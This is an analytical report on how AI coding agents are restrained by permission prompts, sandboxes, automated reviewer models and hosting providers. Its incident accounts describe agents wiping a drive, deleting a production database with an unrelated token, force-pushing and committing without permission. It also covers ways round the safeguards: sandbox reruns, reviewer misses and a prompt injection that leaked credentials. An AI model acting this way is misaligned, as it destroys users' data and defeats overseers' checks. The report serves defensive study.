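The Antigravity case was closer to the kind of command a list can catch. On 27 November 2025, a Greek photographer was using the tool to build an app for sorting photographs. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the photographer only as Tassos M. The agent tried to clear the project's cache but ran the delete command on the whole D: drive, bypassing the Recycle Bin. Tassos had Turbo mode on, so no prompt appeared. Most of the files were also on another drive.

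Tassos accepted part of the blame but also held Google responsible for "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". That seems right, because building an app to sort photographs never requires erasing an entire drive. The harness could have asked before running that command, even in Turbo mode. Such a rule would have prevented this loss while adding almost no extra prompts, though it would leave many other ways to lose files.

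It is unclear whether either loss led Google to change its products. Google told The Register that it was investigating the Antigravity report but didn't announce a fix. It didn't answer Mashable's request for comment on Gupta's case, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. Some Antigravity users have complained that it asks for permission even for commands on their allow list, and one blamed Google's fear of more stories about lost files. The extra prompts could be deliberate caution or a bug. *CRITICAL BUG*, an unverified user report on Google's forum, describes Antigravity wiping a C: drive in July 2026.

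### Approval fatigue

The more prompts people see, the less closely they read them, an effect called approval fatigue. The best public figures come from Claude Code. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then put the rate at 97% in August 2026. The higher figure is surprising because users who allowlist routine commands should see a larger share of risky ones among the remaining prompts. However, Anthropic doesn't explain whether it measured both figures the same way.

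In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people who had already seen more permission prompts were less likely to catch a planted dangerous command. This is better evidence of fatigue than the rate at which users approve prompts.

Many users also remove the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, which it considers nearly equivalent. If these are shares of all active users, as their sum suggests, almost everyone who created a rule allowed nearly any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

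A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. Some of those sessions may have run on disposable machines with nothing valuable on them, where skipping prompts is reasonable, but the figures don't separate these out. Even so, prompts can't be the main protection against a destructive command when so many sessions start without them.

### The case for asking

A user may know things that the rules don't cover, for example that a folder called "old" holds last year's accounts. A permission prompt also lets the user correct an agent that has misunderstood the task before it changes anything. Anthropic accepts that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to automated review is "arguably a regression".

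Prompts also make it clear who authorised an action. The Cursor user whose agent ran `git commit` without permission worried that colleagues would see the user's name on the commit and assume the user had reviewed the code. A prompt would at least have let the user decide whether to commit the code under their name.

Permission prompts can unfairly shift blame onto users. In *Critical incident*, a Cursor employee defended the product by arguing that the agent runs commands only as the user has explicitly allowed. That defense is fair if the user knowingly turned on Run Everything, but poor if they allowlisted `sort` and unknowingly switched on automatic running, or relied on a file protection setting that didn't cover the terminal.

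Prompts would probably work better if they were rare and described what a command would do. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's Auto-review mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats, but they don't report whether users read those prompts more carefully. Tassos knew only a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and might well have approved a line of Windows shell code that was supposed to clear a cache. A prompt reading "This will permanently delete everything on drive D:" would have been much harder to approve by mistake.

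## Sandboxes and network isolation

A permission prompt works only if the user spots the danger in a command before approving it. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and networks a command can reach, whether or not the user noticed the danger. Cursor and OpenAI's Codex sandbox commands by default, and Claude Code has a sandbox that users must turn on. A sandbox can stop an agent from wiping a drive, but it leaves the project itself exposed, along with any online service the agent is allowed to contact.

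### How the operating system restrains a command

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to delete a file or open a network connection. The kernel normally checks only whether the user's account has permission. An agent's commands run under that account, so they can do anything the user can do.

To sandbox a command, the harness starts it under a profile, an additional set of limits that the kernel enforces. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that these limits also apply to every program the command starts. A deletion inside a script therefore fails just as a typed `rm` does, which is the main advantage over a list of commands.

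The coding agents build their sandboxes from a few existing tools:

- Seatbelt, part of macOS, limits a program's access to files and networks. Chrome uses it too, according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*.
- Landlock, part of the Linux kernel, restricts which files a program can use.
- Seccomp, also part of the Linux kernel, blocks unsafe requests to the kernel.
- Bubblewrap, a separate Linux tool, starts a command in an environment that contains only the files and connections the harness has chosen.

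Many programming tasks involve downloading something, so Claude Code doesn't block every connection. Sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each requested site against a list of approved domains. According to Anthropic, programs that ignore the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect at all.

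Network restrictions can inconvenience users. When Cursor introduced finer network controls in version 2.5, one user complained that agents could no longer reach the user's remote database server. The same restriction would stop a mistaken command from reaching a production database.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that without network isolation, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's private keys, and that without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. All three products also make certain files read-only, even inside the project, because a command that could rewrite the harness's own settings could give itself more access the next time they loaded.

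### A test run in a sandbox

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a project's tests with `npm test`. A set-up script downloads a missing package and then tries to delete a folder of old test results, but the script has the wrong path, which points to a "reports" folder in the developer's home directory.

1. The harness checks its permission rules and starts `npm test` under a profile that allows writing only in the project and in temporary folders.
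2. The command starts the set-up script, which inherits the profile.
3. The script contacts the package registry. Under Codex's defaults the connection fails, and the agent has to request network access. In Claude Code, the user or a second model has to approve the registry first. Cursor includes the registry in a built-in list of permitted domains.
4. The script saves the package inside the project, which the profile allows.
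5. The script tries to delete "reports". The folder is outside the project, so the kernel refuses, and the script stops with an error such as "Operation not permitted".
6. The harness passes the error to the model. The agent can correct the path, or it can request to run the command again outside the sandbox.

The last step is the weak point because permission to leave the sandbox covers the whole command, not just the operation that failed. If the user approves the rerun, the script deletes the folder. Claude Code titles the prompt "Bash command (unsandboxed)", but the command is still only `npm test`, which looks harmless. Users who already have an allow rule for `npm test` don't see the prompt, because the rule also approves the rerun.

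When a command failed in Cursor's sandbox, users could skip it, run it without restrictions, or add it to the allowlist, which exempted it from the sandbox from then on, according to Cursor's spring 2026 guide *Terminal*. In the current Auto-review mode, a second model reviews the rerun. A prompt that named the folder the kernel had protected would help the user more than the text of the command does.

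The third step also does not always work as described. In the forum thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user expected a download from apache.org to run without a prompt because Cursor permits that domain by default. A Cursor employee explained that the model requests general network permission without information about which domains are on the list, which triggers the approval process. Such prompts add to approval fatigue without protecting anything.

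### Defaults in Codex, Claude Code and Cursor

The table compares default settings for commands that an agent runs on the user's own computer. OpenAI's guides are undated, but they describe a Windows sandbox that InfoQ (2026) covered in June. WSL2 is a Microsoft feature that runs Linux inside Windows.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the documentation | Undated, probably mid-2026 | October to November 2026 | October to November 2026 |
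| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No | Yes, in the recommended mode |
| What commands can read | Almost any file | Almost any file, including credentials | Almost any file, including private keys |
| What commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders |
| Network access | None | No domains until someone approves them | A built-in list of package registries and developer sites |
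| Windows without WSL2 | Supported | Not supported | Unclear |

Codex has the strictest defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex recommends read-only access when a folder has no version control, because the user couldn't easily recover earlier versions of the files.

Codex also makes the project's whole `.git` folder read-only, so the committed history survives even if a sandboxed command deletes everything else. Claude Code and Cursor protect only certain files in that folder, such as its configuration, so their agents can commit without leaving the sandbox, but a sandboxed command could presumably delete the committed history too.

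The sandbox matters most when a user turns off approval prompts, because no one is reviewing the commands. The products also differ in how they handle this case. Codex users can disable the prompts and keep the sandbox, and the agent then has to work within its limits. Cursor's Run Everything mode has no sandbox. In Claude Code's bypass mode, the sandbox can stay on, but the agent can rerun a blocked command outside it without approval, and commands can contact unapproved domains. Users can prevent both with stricter settings.

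Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* similarly tells users to run such sessions only inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox around the whole program. A container packages a program with its own file system, and a virtual machine simulates a separate computer. In August 2026, however, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code and left the sandbox optional.

A sandbox may also fail to start, for example because a Linux computer lacks bubblewrap. Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to exit instead. Cursor's guide from summer 2026 describes a safer fallback for older Linux kernels, which is to ask the user for approval before running commands.

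### The trouble with Windows

Windows has no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt that suits a coding agent. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex on Windows had no sandbox. Microsoft's AppContainer was too narrow for an agent that runs arbitrary programming tools. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, kept the agent away from the user's actual project and wasn't available in the Home edition of Windows.

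Wiesen's first prototype created an artificial identity with permission to write only in the project, and Windows enforced that limit. The network limit, which Wiesen calls "advisory", was weaker. It changed settings so that common tools sent their traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore those settings and connect directly.

In the redesign, Codex creates two extra Windows accounts and runs the agent's commands under one of them. The Windows firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of the two, the offline account, whichever program sends it. Setting this up requires administrator rights. OpenAI still lists the earlier design as an option in the settings, so network protection can differ considerably between Windows users of Codex.

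Cursor's description of its sandbox's Windows support has changed several times. When Cursor introduced the sandbox in version 2.0, it ran only on Macs. In February 2026, Cursor announced in a post that it had built sandboxing for macOS, Linux and Windows. Plushcap's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, a summary of that post, says that the Windows version used WSL2 and that Cursor was working on better native support. The guide from spring 2026 also required WSL2 on Windows, while the one from summer gave instructions only for macOS and Linux.

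Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, from November 2026, mentions Windows only to note that it lacks one kind of temporary folder. This suggests that some form of sandbox exists on Windows but doesn't show how strong it is. In the forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, an employee told a user that the team was aware of the "best-effort" network limits on Windows. A Windows user can't tell from these statements whether the sandbox would have prevented the loss of whole drives and folders that other Windows users reported.

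Anthropic has been clearer about Windows. Its spring 2026 guide, *Sandboxing*, listed native Windows support as planned, but by November the sandbox still didn't run natively on Windows.

### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from deleting or overwriting a project's files, because the agent has to be able to change them to be useful. In more than half of the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the harm stayed inside the project, where a sandbox's limits on writing would have done little to prevent it.

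Claude Cowork shows that stronger isolation has the same limit. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Cowork launched inside a virtual machine with access only to the folders the user had selected. Cowork still deleted a folder of photographs, presumably because the user had given it access to the desktop it was tidying. Cowork also offers a mode in which the agent can read and write files in a folder but not delete them. That would stop the agent from deleting a photograph, but it could still overwrite one.

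Turning on the sandbox can weaken protection inside the project. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands that change project files run without a prompt, even if the user has chosen to approve every edit. Users who read prompts carefully gain the sandbox's protection but lose the chance to review those changes. Most users approve nearly everything, so for them the sandbox is probably still worthwhile, especially if they commit their work to Git often.

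Credentials are another gap. By default, commands in all three sandboxes can read most of the user's files, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide. An agent that can read a password can use it or leak it. Vendors still have good reason to allow broad reading, since programming tools depend on files scattered across the computer.

Anthropic tested this risk in February 2026. A researcher on its internal security team tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would stop such an attack.

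Vendors now offer ways to restrict reading, most of which users have to set up:

- Since 1 October 2026, Cursor has had an optional mode in which the agent needs approval to read files outside the project.
- OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that can hide files by name, including files inside the project where developers often keep passwords.
- Claude Code can replace a credential with a placeholder. The command sees only the placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value when it forwards a request to an approved site.

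The placeholder prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. If the agent sends a delete request to an approved hosting company, the proxy will insert the real credential and the deletion will go through.

Network isolation is generally coarse. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks a site's name but doesn't inspect the encrypted request, so it can't distinguish a request to list a company's servers from one to delete them. Once a user approves a site, the agent can do anything there that its credentials allow. The agent can also leak data to an approved site. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain too broad to approve without thought, and Cursor's default list of allowed sites includes it.

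The deletion at PocketOS was a remote action, so protecting the developer's own files would not have prevented it. Codex's default block on network access would have stopped such a request until someone approved it.

Some cloud versions of these agents keep secrets away from the agent. In Claude Code on the web, the credentials for the code repository never enter the sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch, and then adds the credential. Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts work. Both rank higher in the hierarchy of hazard controls than a local sandbox.

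Finally, some parts of an agent may run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not its file-editing tools or any MCP servers on the user's computer. If a user hides a password file from sandboxed commands only, Claude can still open it with its file-reading tool. Users also have to exempt programs that don't work in the sandbox, such as Docker's software for running containers. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* argues that agents in operating-system sandboxes constantly need access to the wider computer. Docker offers a competing product, but the list of exceptions in Anthropic's guide supports the argument.

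Like other security software, these sandboxes have had flaws that people found and vendors patched, so users need to keep them up to date.

### Fewer interruptions

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Cursor reported in a post on 18 February 2026 that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026).

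These figures don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better than Cursor's, because Anthropic counted prompts among its own staff and Cursor counted how often agents stopped. The products also had different rules for asking for approval to begin with.

Neither figure measures harm prevented. Turning off every permission prompt would reduce prompts by 100% but make the product more dangerous. A more useful measure would be how often users lost files outside the project with and without the sandbox, or how many of the writes the kernel refused would have caused damage.

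Fewer prompts can still improve safety indirectly, because users may read the remaining ones more carefully and have less reason to turn them off. A vendor would have to measure these effects separately.

### Why vendors built sandboxes

The vendors mainly cite approval fatigue as their reason for adding sandboxes. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists reducing it as a benefit, and Wiesen wanted to free Windows users from choosing between constant approvals and full access. Anthropic writes that the fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch and that it shipped the sandbox as a first step against careless approvals. It also cites prompt injection and gives unintended file deletion as an example of what could go wrong. When Cursor introduced its sandbox, it said that users' allowlists had become too broad and that it wanted fewer interruptions.

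None of these explanations mentions a publicized mishap, though Plushcap's summary of Cursor's February post mentions data loss as a possible result of approving commands automatically. The deletions involving Replit, Gemini CLI and Antigravity had been in the news by then, so they may well have added to the pressure. But only the timing supports this link, and that is the weakest grade of evidence.

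The evidence that security research prompted the change is slightly stronger in Cursor's case. In 2025 Backslash showed how easily commands could get past a denylist, and a few months later Cursor's sandbox addressed a related weakness in allowlists. But Cursor attributed the change to its own observation of how people used allowlists, not to outside research.

Vendors may have chosen some of the defaults partly to reduce interruptions. Broad read access, a ready-made list of permitted sites and an easy way to rerun a failed command all let the agent keep working. If the main aim had been to prevent data loss, the defaults would probably include more protection for the project's own files, such as the automatic snapshots that Cline takes.

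## Automated review in place of user approval

A sandbox applies the same limits to every command, whether or not the user wanted the command run, and a permission prompt leaves the decision to users who approve almost everything. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor offered users the option of having a second model make that decision. In Anthropic's tests, the second model stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. It does worst when an action is dangerous and it is unclear whether the user asked for it.

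### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, an action goes through these steps:

1. The harness lets the agent use tools that can't change anything, such as searching the code, and run commands that match the user's narrower allow rules.
2. It also lets the agent write and edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits through version control.
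3. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The reviewer first acts as a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the reviewer considers it again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the reviewer still blocks the action, the harness tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach, not a way around the block.

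In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode should block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. In the March version, an unattended run ended at that point because there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action. This prevents false alarms from ending unattended runs, but it also removes a safeguard from them.

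A few commands never reach the reviewer. By default, no mode of Claude Code automatically approves a command to delete the whole disk or the user's home folder, even when the user has bypassed permission prompts. A similar rule in Antigravity would probably have saved Tassos's drive.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's written instructions. The harness removes the agent's explanations to keep the review more independent. An agent could otherwise use them to justify a bad action, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

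The harness also removes tool output, where an attacker's planted instructions usually enter a session. But that output may contain facts the reviewer needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made it catch fewer overeager actions. It missed the fewest when it received only the actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

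The harness now gives the reviewer some facts directly. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it checks whether there is any and includes the result. Anthropic added this kind of context, including whether a repository is public, after Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, found attacks that got past the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

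### Danger and consent

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, and auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

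The second review causes many of the missed overeager actions. On its own, the fast filter missed only 6.6% of them, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer false alarms.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The reviewer identifies the force-push as destructive but accepts the user's request as approval, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything.

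An automated reviewer has more trouble judging consent than danger because the command alone doesn't show whether the user agreed to it. A force-push is destructive no matter who requests it, but whether a request to "clean up" permits one depends on what the user meant. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The current rules define consent narrowly. According to Anthropic, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action, and by default no approval in the chat can lift a block on sending private data outside.

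Users can also forbid actions in the chat. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction. No such mechanism enforced Lemkin's code freeze. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so it can be lost if the harness drops that message when shortening a long session. The OpenClaw assistant that deleted more than 200 emails had also lost its instruction. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

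### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of automated review with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

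The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
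| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having the testers review the commands that auto mode allowed would have added little. They stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116), so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Even early on, they approved about five out of six, probably because many didn't read the prompts closely or didn't recognize the danger.

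The testers also had little reason to be careful, since the project wasn't theirs and a mistake would have no consequences for them. A developer working on their own company's database would probably do better. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results don't show how consistently any one person reviews. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers stopped.

The choice of commands is a bigger limitation. The planted commands had no connection to anything the user asked for, so the reviewer could not mistake a vague request for consent. The study therefore mainly tested whether auto mode recognizes danger, which it does well, and largely avoided the problem behind most of the March misses. Anthropic also commissioned the study and used it to justify a new default. The gap is still too large to dismiss, because developers would have to catch more than six times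 as many of these commands as the testers did to match auto mode.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode.

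These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer. If users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode and the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, the reported rates would mean serious harm in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode ones. Auto mode would then do slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its monitoring flagged in each mode.

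Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval for riskier work. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that one engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if the approval prompts work well. But auto mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage, which would make the 2.4% more impressive.

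In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

An independent test produced a much worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 operations scenarios, such as cancelling old jobs on a computing cluster or restarting unhealthy services. The requests varied in how clearly they named their target, how many things they could affect and how much was at stake. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

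Part of this comes from exempting edits inside the project from review. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project, and when the agent couldn't find the proper command, it edited the lists directly. The reviewer never checked those edits, 51 of which were unsafe. Among the actions it checked, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%).

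The choice of cases explains most of the remaining difference from Anthropic's figures. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so a job the agent was allowed to cancel might differ by one letter in its name from a job it had to leave alone. A reviewer that never sees tool output can't look up who owns which job. The planted commands in the August study were clearly dangerous, whereas cancelling the wrong job looks like routine work. Auto mode was more likely to miss an action against a single wrong target than a sweeping one, though Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains part of that pattern.

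As Ji and colleagues stress, the 81% is therefore not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. They tested one model on simulated systems in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. But people do make vague requests about old jobs and branches, and auto mode helped very little with those. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without any checks and 42 with auto mode.

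The reviewer can also miss harm that the text of a command doesn't show. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some tasks hide damage inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended these to 102 tasks. With auto mode, 63% ended in harm, compared with 72% without review. In one task, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a tool that came with it. Auto mode allowed the command, but the tool also replaced a source file's contents with a one-line comment.

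Wu and colleagues replaced both Anthropic's agent and its reviewing model with other companies' models, so their figures reflect the design of auto mode more than the product customers use. They also built an alternative called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox, records what changed and shows the changes to a reviewer. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer, harm on the 102 tasks fell from 63% to 7%. Caper can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a deletion at a hosting company, so it has to cut off outside connections during the trial run.

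Automated review is hard to place in the hierarchy of hazard controls. It works without the user's attention, as an engineering control does, but every decision depends on a model's judgment. The agent also keeps its credentials, so one wrong decision can still let it delete a company's production database.

### From preview to default

Auto mode began as a research preview for the Team plan in the week of 23 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). It reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By late November, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code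 started in auto mode on every plan. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code could ask them once whether to switch.

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the feature as a safer alternative for users who skipped permission checks, and still recommended running it in an isolated environment. Five months later, auto mode was the default for new users, including those who would have read their permission prompts. Anthropic was probably right that the average user is safer with auto mode, given how few dangerous commands the testers caught. Users who review commands carefully are the exception, and they have to know to switch back to manual approval.

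The October extension goes beyond the evidence, because Anthropic states that its August data apply only to Claude Code. A folder of office documents usually has no version control, so if the other apps also exempt edits to the user's files from review, Anthropic's reason for that exemption won't hold for many of their users.

Anthropic also cites Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that the reviewer catches real problems. False alarms alone could produce that figure. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and sessions average 26 actions, about one session in ten will contain a false alarm. Gusto would have to check whether each block was justified to learn which explanation is correct.

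### Auto-review in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor both call their versions Auto-review, and both use a sandbox as the first safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer in Codex considers only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, mainly requests to go beyond the sandbox.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions that no rule covers, except reading and editing project files | Actions that would otherwise need approval, mainly to leave the sandbox | Commands and other calls that neither the allowlist nor the sandbox covers |
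| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's instructions | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its actions and their output | The proposed call, the user's current request and custom instructions |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Not stated |
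| On by default | Yes, since August 2026 on several plans | No | Yes, since June 2026 |

The sandbox greatly reduces the reviewer's work. Trębacz and colleagues describe an internal snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, whereas manual approval would have prompted the user 720 times.

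Neither Codex's nor Cursor's reviewer considers a sandboxed command that deletes source code inside the user's project. Claude Code sends such a command to its reviewer unless a rule already allows it, and its default rules tell the reviewer to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison partly because it would never have sent most of the harmful actions in their tasks to its reviewer.

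Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's Codex reviewer sees tool output and the agent's visible messages. It can also look things up itself, so it could check who owns a job before the agent cancels it. But an attacker or the agent may have written some of the text it uses as evidence. In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. Nobody has published a test of both products on the same overeager actions, so it isn't clear which approach works better.

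Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection attacks on AI agents with and without automated review. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without review, so the models account for nearly all of Claude's resistance. Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex made more difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem.

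Codex users have to turn Auto-review on, and OpenAI added a command-line option for this in August 2026 (Vaughan, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026). Cursor's documentation, by contrast, named Auto-review as the default by 23 June (Tech Dev Notes, *Cursor Docs*, 2026), and the company also moved existing users over with the pre-ticked box on permission prompts. A reply in the thread *Run mode not respected* called the box "an intentional nudge". The user who started another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, thought the allowlist setting kept failing to save, but the mode was switching each time they pressed Enter to approve a command.

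### What prompted automated review

None of the three vendors names a publicized mishap as the reason for automated review. Anthropic cites approval fatigue and its own incident log, which includes the deleted branches, an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database. In August it also cited productivity, reporting that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues also cite fatigue and lost working time, and Cursor promotes longer runs with fewer prompts.

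Some of auto mode's rules closely match well-known incidents. The default list of blocked commands includes `terraform destroy`, which an agent had used to delete the DataTalks.Club database a month before the preview. But anyone listing dangerous commands would include it, so the match is weak evidence that Anthropic was responding to that incident. Auto mode is also meant to stop an agent from searching for other credentials after a login fails, which resembles what happened at PocketOS. Anthropic had described that rule in March, a month before the PocketOS deletion, so it took the case from its own log rather than from PocketOS.

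## Delayed deletion and narrower credentials at infrastructure providers

If a harness lets a dangerous command through, the company that stores the data can still limit the damage. In April 2026, a Cursor agent asked the hosting company Railway to delete a volume holding PocketOS's production database, and Railway's API deleted it immediately. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours, which protects all its customers against mistakes by both agents and people. It has done much less about the token the agent used, which had far broader permissions than PocketOS knew.

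### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account of Friday 24 April:

1. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk attached to a service. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
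3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume, which held the production data.
5. The volume's backups disappeared as well. The newest copy PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that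 deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Afterwards the agent wrote what Crane calls a confession, in which it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. The agent also quoted one of its rules, which forbade destructive Git commands. Read literally, that rule didn't cover what the agent did, which was to send a request to a hosting company.

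### Railway's explanation

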